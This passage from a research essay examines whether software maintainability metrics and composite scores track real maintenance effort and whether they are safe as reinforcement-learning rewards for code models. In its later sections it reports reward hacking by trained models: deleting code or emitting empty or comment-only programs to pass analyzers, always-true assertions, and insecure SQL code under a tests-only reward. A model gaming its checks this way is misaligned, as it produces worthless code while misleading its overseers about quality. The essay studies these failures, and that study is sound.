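| MI | 69.4 | 107.0 |

The score rises by 38 points, and 26 of them come from the line count. If the five pieces are sensible steps with clear names, a reader probably benefits. If someone cut the function every ten lines and passed eight variables from each piece to the next, the reader has to jump between five places to follow one calculation. The index is 107 either way. And if a tool applies the formula to the whole file instead of averaging over functions, the same cut *lowers* the score slightly, from 69.4 to 68.5, because the lines and symbols are all still there and the complexity has gone from 10 to 14. (This ignores the few extra lines that the new functions need.)

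MI also gives much more weight to length than to branching. Halving the number of lines adds 11.2 points, while one extra decision subtracts 0.23, so a programmer could halve a function's length, add 48 branches and still raise the score. MI and cyclomatic complexity can therefore give conflicting results, even though MI's formula includes cyclomatic complexity. Kadam cites a study of MaintainCoder in which the two metrics moved in opposite directions. In the same study, some multi-agent systems wrote code that had a high MI but no longer worked correctly after the requirements changed.

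Many researchers rescale the index to run from 0 to 100 by expressing it as a percentage of 171 and setting negative values to zero, which turns 69 and 107 into 41 and 63. An older version, which *Beyond Correctness* (2024) uses to evaluate AI-written code, also adds 50 sin(√(2.4C)) before rescaling, where C is the proportion of comments. If a fifth of the code is comments, this adds about 32 points, nearly as much as splitting the function into five. The bonus is the same for a helpful explanation, a standard copyright notice and commented-out code. Commented-out code was among the things the raters in the study by Schnappinger and colleagues disliked most. A later version of the index dropped comments for similar reasons.

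The formula breaks down for very small programs. A one-line function that returns zero has no decisions and a volume of 2, so its MI is 167, or 98 on the rescaled version. Deleting that line reduces the volume to zero. Since −5.2 ln V grows without limit as V approaches zero, a scale capped at 100 gives an empty program a perfect score. Kadam's review lists deleting code to get a perfect maintainability score among the documented ways that models have gamed analyzers.

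### Evidence from people reading code

Cognitive complexity has the best evidence of any of these metrics. Muñoz Barón and colleagues searched 7,068 papers for experiments on how well people understand code and found ten with usable data, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. None of the experiments had used cognitive complexity, so nobody had chosen the snippets to suit it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the participants' results for each snippet, calculated the correlation with cognitive complexity within each experiment, and pooled the correlations.

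| What the experiments measured | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Participants' ratings (higher = easier) | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Time and errors combined | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.54 corresponds to about 29% of the variation between snippets in average time, which is far better than earlier results. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that when Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics in a single experiment with professional developers, only one correlated with time, at 0.11. The weak result for correct answers may mean that people worked more slowly on difficult code until they got it right. That would still matter for maintainability, because slower work costs more.

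The experiments differ considerably from maintenance, though. Participants calculated what a snippet would output, answered questions, filled in gaps, gave ratings or looked for a bug, but nobody had to make the code do something new. In six of the ten experiments, all the participants were students. The snippets were simple, with a median cognitive complexity of 4 or less in nine of the ten sets. The correlations are also raw, so they may partly reflect that longer snippets take longer to read.

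### How much of the signal is size

Longer code takes more time to read and has room for more branches and faults. A complexity metric can therefore correlate with reading time or faults simply because all three grow with length, which statisticians call a confounder.

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared several metrics with the effort of maintaining four systems that did the same job. The metrics were the Maintainability Index (MI), a set of structural measures, plain size, and two code smells, God Class (a class that does too much) and Feature Envy (a method that mostly uses another class's data). MI predicted effort poorly and simple measures of size did better, according to the summary in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*. Effort is the right thing to measure, and very few studies measure it. But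 with only four systems, a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in 24.

Improta and colleagues had far more data and a weaker outcome, the number of problems that analyzers found. They first correlated each metric with that number and then repeated the calculation with length held constant. The standard formula for such a partial correlation is:

r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

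Here x is the metric, y the number of problems and z the length. In human-written Java, Halstead volume correlated with problems at 0.49 and length did at 0.55. Suppose that volume and length correlate at 0.85, a made-up but plausible figure. The numerator is then 0.49 − 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.02, the denominator is 0.44 and the result is about 0.05, which matches the adjusted figure the researchers found. For the same code, adjusting for length reduced cyclomatic complexity's correlation with problems from about 0.49 to 0.13. The maintainability index's correlation went from −0.51 to −0.01, so the index added essentially nothing once length was known.

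One assistant, DeepSeek-Coder, produced code that reversed the expected pattern. Among its Python functions, a higher MI went with more faults in how functions and classes were set up, with an adjusted correlation of 0.49. In Java, the correlation was 0.42. The model often produced simple class structures that served no purpose, which score well on MI because it mostly penalizes length and branching.

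*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) gives a similar result for programs with a built-in language model. Of 52 candidate metrics, 42 provided no signal beyond code size. Eight of the other ten count the distinct things a program involves rather than measuring how much code it has, which suggests that structure can matter apart from length. However, seven of those eight were the paper's own proposals, and the sample had only 118 cases.

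Matching on size may also explain a result from real projects. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code that developers had labelled as AI-generated with older human code from the same projects, usually matched to within 20% in length. The differences were small on more than 50 metrics. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because developers use AI carefully on real work. It is equally possible that most of the metrics largely track length, so matching the lengths removed most of the difference.

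A good objection to holding length constant is that it can remove too much. A program may be long because its task requires a lot of code or because its author wrote more than the task required. Length is a confounder in the first case, but in the second it is part of the fault, and a study that adjusts for it will hide a real effect. The two cases are hard to separate when every function does something different. *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) gave four models the same 85 C# tasks and found that the models' cyclomatic complexity scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 across tasks. Much of the variation in the metric therefore comes from the difficulty of the task.

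GRPO compares only solutions to the same task, so this source of error largely disappears. If one of eight solutions is three times as long as the others, the task cannot be the reason. The studies of size are therefore strong evidence against using these metrics to compare different functions or projects, but weaker evidence against using them to rank solutions within a group. The systems that Sjøberg and colleagues studied also all had the same job to do, and size was a comparatively good measure of maintainability there. Even within a group, though, the shortest solution may be short because it squeezes everything into one unreadable expression.

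### Conflicting verdicts

Metrics that measure the same quality should usually agree on which code is better. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents maintain existing projects, compared working solutions from 20 models with the human originals. Fifteen of the models scored higher than the humans on Pylint, but all 20 scored lower on MI. *SWE-CI* treats Pylint as a measure of surface style and MI as a measure of real maintainability, and concludes that the models write tidy but complicated code.

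Improta and colleagues found the opposite on MI, with AI-written functions scoring higher than human ones, and attributed this to length. The assistants' functions had about half as many lines and often lacked checks that the human versions contained. The results may conflict because those assistants wrote single functions from scratch, while the agents in *SWE-CI* edited existing projects. Adding a branch to an existing function often takes fewer lines than writing a new one, but it makes the existing function longer and lowers its MI. The difference in length may not hold for newer models. When Improta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 difficult tasks, its Python functions were almost exactly as long as the human ones.

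Ghalandarian and colleagues scored their 340 C# solutions for quality, using complexity, nesting, style and similar properties, and found a correlation of only 0.075 between that score and correctness. The true link may be even weaker, because correctness was itself one of the five parts of the quality score. But this result is little evidence against metrics, because the models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 3) failed in only 16 cases, which left hardly any variation in correctness for quality to correlate with.

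*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that, on harder programming problems, solutions that passed the tests had a higher Maintainability Index (MI) and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that failed. This link was too weak to help choose between models. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models and found that neither correctness nor model size predicted which one wrote the most maintainable code, as measured by MI and a second indicator.

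These correlations cannot show whether a quality metric is valid, because even a perfect measure of maintainability might correlate weakly with correctness. A correlation near zero does support the earlier point that a test reward carries little information about quality.

### A metric based on a project's history

*The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (Amit and Feitelson, 2020) presents the strongest counterexample to the claim that no good metric exists. Its metric, CCP, is the share of a project's commits that fix bugs, where a commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. CCP can be calculated without examining the code itself. It appeals because people can disagree about what good code looks like and still agree that bugs are bad. It also works the same way in any programming language.

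A program finds the fixes by searching commit messages for about 50 expressions, such as "bug" and "failure". It subtracts matches that point to something else, such as "fixed indentation" or "not an error", and counts the commit as a fix if anything is left. In a test on 1,100 commits that people had labelled by hand, it was right 93% of the time. It caught 84% of the fixes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the other commits. If p is the true share of fixes and h the share that the program flags, then:

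h = 0.84p + 0.042(1 − p), so p = (h − 0.042) / 0.798

A project with 30% of its commits flagged therefore has a CCP of about 32%.

Amit and Feitelson calculated the corrective commit probability (CCP), the estimated share of commits that fix bugs, for 7,557 large, active projects on GitHub. The worst tenth spent at least six times as much of their effort on bug fixes as the best tenth. A project's CCP in one year correlated at 0.86 with its CCP in the next, so the metric evidently captures something lasting about a project. It also agreed with developers' own opinions, since it was higher in files and projects whose commit messages mentioned low quality or technical debt, or contained swearing. As a check, the researchers tried two words that should have nothing to do with quality. Files with "algorithm" in their commit messages had about the same CCP as others, but files with "function"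 had a much higher one, so some of the agreement may come from how people write messages.

CCP has its own confounder, because developers can fix only the bugs that somebody finds. Google's most popular projects had an average CCP of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for its others, probably because more users meant more bug reports. When a project's core developers left, its CCP improved by 5 percentage points, though the code itself probably did not. A team that splits each new feature into many small commits will also have a lower share of fixes. Finally, CCP reflects how often things go wrong, which is only part of maintainability. A project with few bugs could still be very slow to extend.

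Even so, this single number has better evidence behind it than MI does, which undermines premise 2 as a general statement about software. But it is no use as a reward for new code. Amit and Feitelson point out that it applies only after bugs have been found, whereas code metrics are available as soon as someone writes the code. A function that a model has just written has no commits, so its share of fixes is undefined.

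Waiting for solutions to build up a history would not solve the problem, because GRPO needs a score for all eight solutions in a group and a real project would adopt only one. Even if eight copies of the project adopted one solution each, the differences would take a very long time to show. Suppose one solution leads to fixes in 20% of later commits and another in 25%. Each copy would need about 560 commits for that gap to be twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling a difference from chance. Most of those commits would also concern other parts of the project, written by other people.

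## Combining many metrics into one score

CCP cannot score new code, so a training run has to use static metrics instead, each of which covers only part of maintainability. The obvious next step is to combine many of them into one number, called a composite score. Several companies sell tools that do this. Robeyns and Aitchison built their training reward the same way, from a library of checks based on an industry standard.

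### What combining can correct

The main statistical argument for combining metrics is that averaging reduces error. Suppose each metric gives a program the score m_i = q + e_i, where q is the program's true quality and e_i is the metric's error. If the errors are independent, one metric will often be too high where another is too low, and averaging k metrics divides the variance of the error by k.

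Real metrics seem to measure different things. *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) compared commercial Java and C# systems. Among systems with about 4% of their code in highly complex functions, the share of duplicated code ranged from 3% to 38%, so a complexity metric alone would have missed large differences in duplication. Improta and colleagues also cite evidence that combinations of size, branching and symbol counts are better than any single metric at predicting how hard code is to understand.

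Errors that all the metrics share are a different matter. Call the shared part s, so that m_i = q + s + e_i. For any weights w_i that add up to 1:

Σ w_i m_i = q + s + Σ w_i e_i

Good weights can shrink the last term, but they don't change s. The table shows how strongly an equally weighted average of the metrics correlates with true quality when each metric alone has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality.

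| Metrics averaged | All errors independent | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

In the last column, no number of extra metrics raises the correlation above 0.63.

The most likely shared error is sensitivity to size, which affects most static metrics. Other errors are common to all the metrics because none measures the relevant property. If someone swaps the names "price" and "quantity" throughout a function, the counts of lines, branches, symbols and duplicates stay the same, and a check that names are real words still passes, but the next person to edit the function will probably introduce a bug.

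Composite scores miss a wrong abstraction in the same way. The plug-in version of the export program consists of small, simple files, so it would score well on almost any composite. It would score just as well if the team kept changing all the formats at once, even though that team should use the single function.

### Rules for combining the numbers

The simplest composite score is a weighted sum, which multiplies each metric by a fixed weight and adds the results. This assumes that faults trade off at a constant rate, so a large enough improvement in one metric makes up for any decline in another.

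Whoever combines the metrics also has to justify the weights. SonarQube estimates how many minutes each rule violation would take to repair and adds up the minutes. This measures the work needed to remove a fault, whereas maintainability depends on the work the fault causes if it stays. For example, a misleading variable name takes a minute to change but may waste somebody's afternoon if left alone. The estimates are also rough, and Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, cite earlier studies that found them generally too high.

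Code Health, a score from the software company CodeScene, also adds up penalties. For Java, it looks for 25 kinds of code smell, such as duplicated code and classes that do too much, and combines their number and severity into a score from 1 to 10 for each file.

GitHub rates a project by its most severe finding. According to its *Metrics and scores reference*, maintainability is "Excellent" if the analyzer finds nothing, "Good" if the worst finding is a note, "Fair" if it is a warning and "Poor" if it is an error. Reliability is rated separately on the same scale. Under this scheme, small faults never add up to a serious one, and strengths never make up for a serious fault. A GitHub tutorial describes a project with 128 findings, including 40 errors that all break the same rule. Fixing all 40 raises its reliability rating from Poor to Fair, but fixing only 39 would leave it at Poor.

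Such a rule can work well for blocking bad code, but as a reward it would produce many ties. If all eight solutions in a group contain a warning and none contains an error, they all get Fair and the model learns nothing from the task. The rule also tends to rate larger projects lower. If each file has a 1% chance of containing an error, a project with 10 files has about a 10% chance of a Poor rating and a project with 100 files has about a 63% chance.

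The Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy, uses thresholds instead. Heitlager and colleagues designed SIG's model partly because averages hide the worst code. The model sorts functions into four risk levels by cyclomatic complexity (up to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 50, and above 50) and calculates the share of the system's lines of code at each level. A system gets the lowest of five ratings for complexity if more than 50% of its lines are at the second level, more than 15% at the third, or more than 5% at the fourth.

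Suppose a system has 95 functions of five lines each with no branches, and five functions of 105 lines each with a complexity of 60. Its average complexity is low, at about 4, but 52.5% of its lines are in functions at the highest risk level, so it gets the lowest mark.

Thresholds ignore differences within a level, so functions with complexities of 21 and 50 count the same, while 50 and 51 count differently. Heitlager and colleagues set the boundaries from experience. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. How SIG Measures Maintainability* describes a later version, in which a system earns five stars for a property if it is in the top 5% of a benchmark collection, and four if it is in the next 30%. The collection now has more than 18,000 systems, according to Software Improvement Group's *Maintainability Model 2024 update*. These ratings are relative, so unchanged code can lose stars when other companies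 improve theirs.

The SIG model also marks total size, duplication, function length and unit tests (small tests of individual functions), then averages the relevant marks for each part of maintainability. In the paper's example, a system with much duplication and long functions still gets a middling mark for analysability because the system as a whole is small. Averaging therefore brings back the fixed trade-offs of a weighted sum. Averaging again would give a single overall mark, but Heitlager and colleagues saw little added value in that because separate marks show a team what to fix. This objection matters less for a reward, since GRPO uses only the total.

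Finally, researchers can ask experts to rate some code and have a learning algorithm find the combination of metrics that best reproduces the ratings. Nobody has to choose weights, and the result can be more flexible than a sum. For example, it might count a long method as a fault only if it is also deeply nested. This approach assumes that new code will resemble the rated code. It also assumes that the raters were right, because the fitted model will reproduce their mistakes too.

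### When the weights decide the ranking

Suppose program P has complicated functions but hardly any duplicated code, while program Q has simple functions but more duplicated code. An analyst scores both programs from 0 to 10 on three qualities, where 10 is best, and combines the scores using two different sets of weights.

| Program | Simple functions | Little duplication | Few rule violations | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
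|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Q | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The first set of weights ranks Q higher, and the second ranks P higher. A team that usually changes one function at a time could justify the first set. The second would suit a team that often has to change a tax rule that appears in many places. In a GRPO group with only these two programs, switching the weights would swap their advantages of +1 and −1, so training would push the model in the opposite direction.

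The choice of scale can have the same effect. If one analyst gives zero points for 20% duplication and another gives zero only for 100%, each percentage point of duplication counts five times as much for the first analyst, so the two could agree on the weights and still disagree about the ranking.

Real measurements conflict like this too. Most of the models in *SWE-CI* scored better than the human programmers on one of Pylint and MI and worse on the other, so a composite of the two could rank those models above or below the humans, depending on the weights.

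However, weights matter only when there is a trade-off. If P had also scored 8 for simple functions, it would be at least as good as Q on everything, and any set of positive weights would rank it first. A training run could therefore compare solutions under many sets of weights and reward one over another only when it scores higher under all of them. This would lose some of the signal but avoid the most arbitrary judgements.

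### How well composites predict expert ratings

In *Learning a Classifier for Prediction of Maintainability based on Static Analysis Tools* (2019), Schnappinger, Osman and colleagues trained models to predict how consultants at itestra, a software firm that employed one of the researchers, would judge code. The researchers and consultants labelled 345 Java classes from three systems as easy to maintain, improvable or hard to maintain. The researchers then tried 21 learning algorithms to predict these labels from 67 measurements of each class, which came from three static analysis tools.

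The best algorithm, a decision tree, matched 81% of the labels. Always guessing the most common label would have matched 53%, and a rule using only one measurement matched 71%. The tree was poor at recognizing the middle category and labelled 9% of the hard classes as easy. The 81% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the tree's settings using the same data they used to report its accuracy.

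Later studies used the expert-rated dataset from 2020 and mostly reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen maintainable file gets a better score than a randomly chosen unmaintainable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner reached 0.82 in *Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction Based on Static Code Metrics*, about the same as the average expert's 0.83. Class size and method size predicted the ratings best. In the 2019 study, duplication and method length had been among the best predictors, but class size had not.

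*Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction* (Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work on the 304 publicly available classes. The best model, which used 33 metrics, had an AUC of 0.97, but a model that used only class size reached 0.95. On projects left out of the training data, the best average AUC was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so performance on an unfamiliar project is hard to predict.

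Borg and colleagues then compared this model with commercial scores on the same 304 files:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model fitted to 33 metrics | 0.97 |
| CodeScene's Code Health | 0.95 |
| Lines of code alone | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| SonarQube's total repair time | 0.86 |
| Average human expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's repair time relative to development time | 0.60 |

The researchers have a stake in the result. Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of Code Health, Borg leads the company's research, and Ezzouhri was an intern there. They disclose these ties and report that a simple line count did as well as their own product. Of the 66 files the experts had judged hard to maintain, Code Health at its default threshold finds about 51, with six false alarms. Flagging every file over 275 lines finds about 47, with seven false alarms.

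SonarQube's relative score failed because of how it corrects for size. It divides the estimated repair time by the time needed to write the code, which is set at about half an hour per line. One five-line class had three minor violations with an estimated repair time of 35 minutes. Dividing that by 150 minutes of writing time gives 23%, which earns a D on a scale from A to E, although the experts considered the class maintainable. By the same formula, a 500-line file could need 12 hours of repairs and still get an A. Dividing by length therefore produced an error in the opposite direction from the shared size error it is the obvious way to remove. *Beyond Functional Correctness* also divides its analyzer counts by lines of code, so it may make short programs look worse than they are.

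Most of these scores beat the average expert, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the target is a consensus of several experts, in which individual disagreements partly cancel out. Experts also give coarse answers, which may be part of why they do worse. Bertrand and colleagues found that class size had an AUC of 0.95 as a full scale, but only 0.84 as a yes-or-no rule with a cut-off at 275 lines.

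A more serious limitation is that the ratings are opinions about effort, not measurements of it. If experts overestimate the harm that length does, a composite with the same bias will match their ratings and appear more accurate than it is. Some evidence for Code Health doesn't depend on opinion. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier studies of commercial projects, in which files in the lowest band had 15 times as many defects as healthy files and took 124% longer to change. But low-scoring files are probably also longer, which could explain some of the difference.

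The best evidence that composites measure more than size comes from finer ratings. Bertrand and colleagues also predicted each class's average rating on a scale from 0 to 3. Using all the metrics instead of class size alone cut the mean squared error by a third, from 0.27 to 0.18. The extra metrics therefore help little in spotting very bad files but considerably more in grading files precisely, which is closer to what a reward has to do.

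### Results on AI-written code

Fitted composites may not carry over to code written by language models. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, tested whether existing readability models could guide the training of language models. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo wrote 120 short Java programs, and 390 programmers rated them. The four readability models had all scored above 0.8 on accuracy or a similar measure in their developers' own tests. On the AI-written programs, their scores agreed only weakly with the programmers' ratings, and only one model, which combines 104 features, reached a moderate correlation. The programmers also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any model could do. Kadam cites a later Java benchmark on which the same 104-feature model had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings, which means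 it explained about 10% of the variation in them.

More recent studies use composites to predict how well AI agents handle code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that Code Health predicted how much text an agent had to process to review 465 agent-written changes. It also cites a study in which AI tools were more likely to introduce defects into code with low Code Health. Results for the Maintainability Index were less consistent, since its correlation with agents' success at fixing reported problems varied by model. These results matter if agents will do the maintenance, but they don't show whether a composite tracks the effort of human maintainers.

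Nobody appears to have repeated Borg and colleagues' comparison on AI-written code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a literature review, found that studies typically infer maintainability from code smells and similar signs instead of measuring later effort. Testing a composite score against such results would be circular because many composites count the same smells. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that measures based on reviewers' effort and the time needed to modify code after a failure may capture maintenance costs better.

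### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

A composite score could predict ratings of AI-written code well and still fail as a reward, because a reward has to separate much more similar programs. The rated dataset runs from classes of a few lines to very long ones, and the extremes are easy to tell apart. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for quality across ordinary files and 5 points for the score's error. The score's correlation with quality is then 10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89. Among eight solutions to one task, the standard deviation of quality might be only 2 points. With the same error, the correlation falls to 2 / √(2² + 5²) = 0.37. The real drop would be smaller, because errors caused by differences between tasks don't affect comparisons between solutions to the same task.

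*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment in which programmers changed code that others had written with or without AI help, used Code Health as one of its measures. With the standard settings, many short solutions to one task would probably get the same score, so the experiment used a stricter configuration that detects finer differences in small samples. This configuration counted a method as complex at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of the usual 9.

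A bigger problem is that training a model on a score can break the link between what the score measures and real faults. The programmers who wrote the rated files were not trying to raise a composite score, and in code like theirs, length often accompanies real faults such as functions that do too much. Line count predicted the expert ratings as well as Code Health did, but as a reward it would teach a model to squeeze several statements onto one line, even if the code also had to pass tests. An AUC of 0.95 for predicting ratings therefore does not show that a composite is safe to train on.

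A composite score can be harder to exploit than a single metric if gaming one part worsens another. For example, squeezing statements onto one line lowers the line count but breaks style rules. How much this helps depends on how the parts are combined. Under a weighted sum, a model can gain by improving the easiest part and ignoring the rest. A threshold removes the incentive to keep improving a part once that part passes. Scoring code by its worst fault rewards a model only for removing the most serious faults. However, both of these methods give many solutions the same score.

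People can exploit such scores too. Heitlager and colleagues warned that when developers know someone is measuring test coverage, the share of code that tests run, coverage may rise without any more real testing. A test can run a function without checking the result. Their remedy was to count assertions, the statements that check results, but a developer or a model could also raise that count by adding assertions that are always true, such as that one equals one.

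## What happens when models are trained on analyzer scores

Reinforcement learning tends to produce shortcuts like these always-true assertions because it reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior the designers never thought of. A score that closely tracks quality in ordinary code can therefore stop doing so once a model is trained on it.

### How optimization breaks a good proxy

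Selection alone is enough to show the effect. Suppose a developer draws n solutions from a model and keeps the one with the highest analyzer score (best-of-n). Among 999 of every 1,000 solutions, the score correlates with quality at 0.9. The other one is an exploit, such as an empty file, which gets the highest possible score although its quality is five standard deviations below average. The table shows the expected quality of the kept solution, in standard deviations above average.

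| Solutions drawn | Chance of keeping an exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | +0.9 |
| 50 | 5% | +1.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.1 |

Every row uses the same score, and the exploit is too rare to have much effect on the score's correlation with quality. Drawing more solutions improves the result at first, because some of them are better, and then worsens it, because one of them is the exploit. Reinforcement learning selects for high scores more strongly than this. A training run draws many thousands of solutions, and each time an exploit earns a high reward, the algorithm makes it more likely to come up again.

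Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a large scoring model stood in for the humans. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate it and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in rose, levelled off and then often fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the stand-in's score followed a simple curve:

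gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimized model has moved from the original, and α and β are constants for each imitation. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d). The peak was higher with larger imitations. These experiments used ordinary text, but the mechanism is not specific to it.

*The Verification Horizon* warned about fixed rewards in June 2026. That warning fits the same reasoning, because a stronger model needs fewer attempts to find a way to exploit such a reward.

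### How a small quality term can take over

Developers who distrust their quality score may give it only a small weight, λ, so that a solution earns 1 + λq if it passes the tests, where q is its quality score. As the earlier example of a 0.1 bonus showed, GRPO undoes this precaution on tasks the model has already solved. If every solution in a group passes, the mean reward is 1 + λ(mean q) and the standard deviation is λ(sd q). The advantage of solution *i* is then:

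A_i = λ(q_i − mean q) / (λ sd q) = (q_i − mean q) / sd q

The weight cancels out, so a λ of 0.001 and a λ of 1,000 produce the same update. The next table shows how much higher the advantage is for a clean solution (q = 1) than for a bloated one (q = 0).

| Weight λ | Seven of eight pass, four of them clean | All eight pass, four of them clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.00 |

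The weight works as intended while one solution still fails. Once that solution passes too, the pressure towards clean code becomes seven times as strong with the larger weight and 66 times as strong with the smaller one. The balance between correctness and quality therefore depends largely on the share of tasks the model has already solved, which grows during training.

Trivial findings get the same amplification. Suppose all eight solutions pass the tests and only one lacks a docstring, a short description at the top of a function. That solution's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it alone had failed the tests. The penalty is just as large if the analyzer was wrong about the docstring.

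The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. The advantage is then λ(q_i − mean q), so a small weight stays small. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues trained two of their four models this way in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), though they don't give this problem as the reason. Developers could also treat small differences in score as ties. An older training method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), compares each reward with a critic's estimate instead of with a group, so the cancellation does not arise in this form.

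### What the rewards counted

The first attempts date from 2023. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* used a compiler to check programs for errors as the model wrote them, partly because most real code comes without a large set of tests. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model to write better unit tests. They rewarded tests that contained an assertion and called the right function, and penalized bad habits such as duplicate assertions. The trained model did up to 21% better on such measures than the original. Neither project aimed to make whole programs easier to maintain.

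Three later studies used analyzers that check for at least some maintainability problems:

| Quality score | Full reward | Models | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + W), where W is a weighted count of findings | 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests + 0.5 × quality | Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 2 1B | 200 synthetic Python problems |
| 1 if a type checker finds nothing, otherwise 0 | Average of quality and the share of tests passed, or −1 if the code does not run | Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.5B, 3B and 7B | 2,038 programming problems |
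| Pylint score divided by 10 | The quality score alone, if the code can be parsed | Four coding models of 7B to 8B | 1,438 hard programming problems |

(The B stands for billions of parameters, so all of these models are small.)

The first row covers *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, by Robeyns and Aitchison. They started from a list of code weaknesses published by CISQ, an industry consortium, and built a library that combines existing analyzers with their own checks. It looks for problems including complicated functions, unused code, missing docstrings, security holes, slow loops and careless error handling. Each finding adds between 0.5 and 10 to W, depending on its severity.

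Under this formula, removing the last few findings raises the score the most. One low-severity finding, which adds 1 to W, halves the score of a clean program, while a tenth lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. As printed, the full reward can also be higher for clean code that doesn't work than for working code with a flaw. A clean program that fails every test earns 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding, worth 2.5, earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64. However, the paper also describes the quality reward as an average score. If the average is over the library's four categories of finding, the working program earns 0.91, more than the clean program's 0.70.

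The second row is REAL, which Yao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They trained with PPO and used separate detectors for security and maintainability. The maintainability detector is MyPy, a program that checks whether Python code declares the type of data each function takes and returns, and whether the code is consistent with those declarations. In the paper's example, a function declares a temperature as text and then multiplies it by 9/5. Type annotations help maintainers, but a fully annotated program can still be hard to follow. A model could also satisfy many of these checks by giving everything the type "Any", which makes MyPy accept any value.

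The third row is the study by Ouyang and colleagues, who compared five rewards and used the Pylint score for one of them. Unlike the rewards in the other two rows, the Pylint reward includes no tests.

### What training did to the scores and to correctness

The models learned what the analyzers rewarded. The clearest figures come from Yao and colleagues, who tested each version of their largest model on 519 new problems:

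| 7B model | Passes the tests | Passes the type check | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Original, asked for maintainable code | 56% | 23% | 16% |
| Trained to imitate good solutions | 53% | 87% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning, type check only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 67% | 92% | 62% |

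The combined reward raised the pass rate on the type check from 16% to 92%, and the model passed the tests exactly as often as the one trained on tests alone. Asking the original model for maintainable code achieved very little, so a missing instruction alone doesn't explain its low pass rate. The main weakness is that MyPy supplied both the reward and the final measurement. The study therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy, but not whether people would find its code easier to change.

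The run with tests alone provides evidence on faul_sname's conjecture that a test reward makes other qualities worse. It made no difference to type checks at this size, but it made security much worse. On a set of database tasks, the share of the 7B model's programs with no detected security hole fell from 88% to 6%, while the share that passed the tests rose from 65% to 87%. The hole is SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into an input field. Pasting the user's input into the command is probably the easiest way to pass the tests, and the reward did not penalize it. Security also got much worse in both smaller models. With the combined reward, every program from the 7B model passed the security check and 86% passed the tests.

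Rewarding quality alone caused a different failure. In early experiments on security tasks, Yao and colleagues found that the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no faults for an analyzer to find. Their smallest model did something similar in the maintainability experiment. After training on the type check alone, 99.8% of its programs passed that check, but the share passing the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. The 7B model's test pass rate fell by only about three percentage points. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps a larger model can add annotations without breaking its solution, so it earns nearly the full reward before it discovers programs that pass the check without solving the task.

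Robeyns and Aitchison compared each of their three models with a copy trained on the same problems without the quality term. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Quality without / with the quality term | Share of tests passed without / with it |
|---|---|---|
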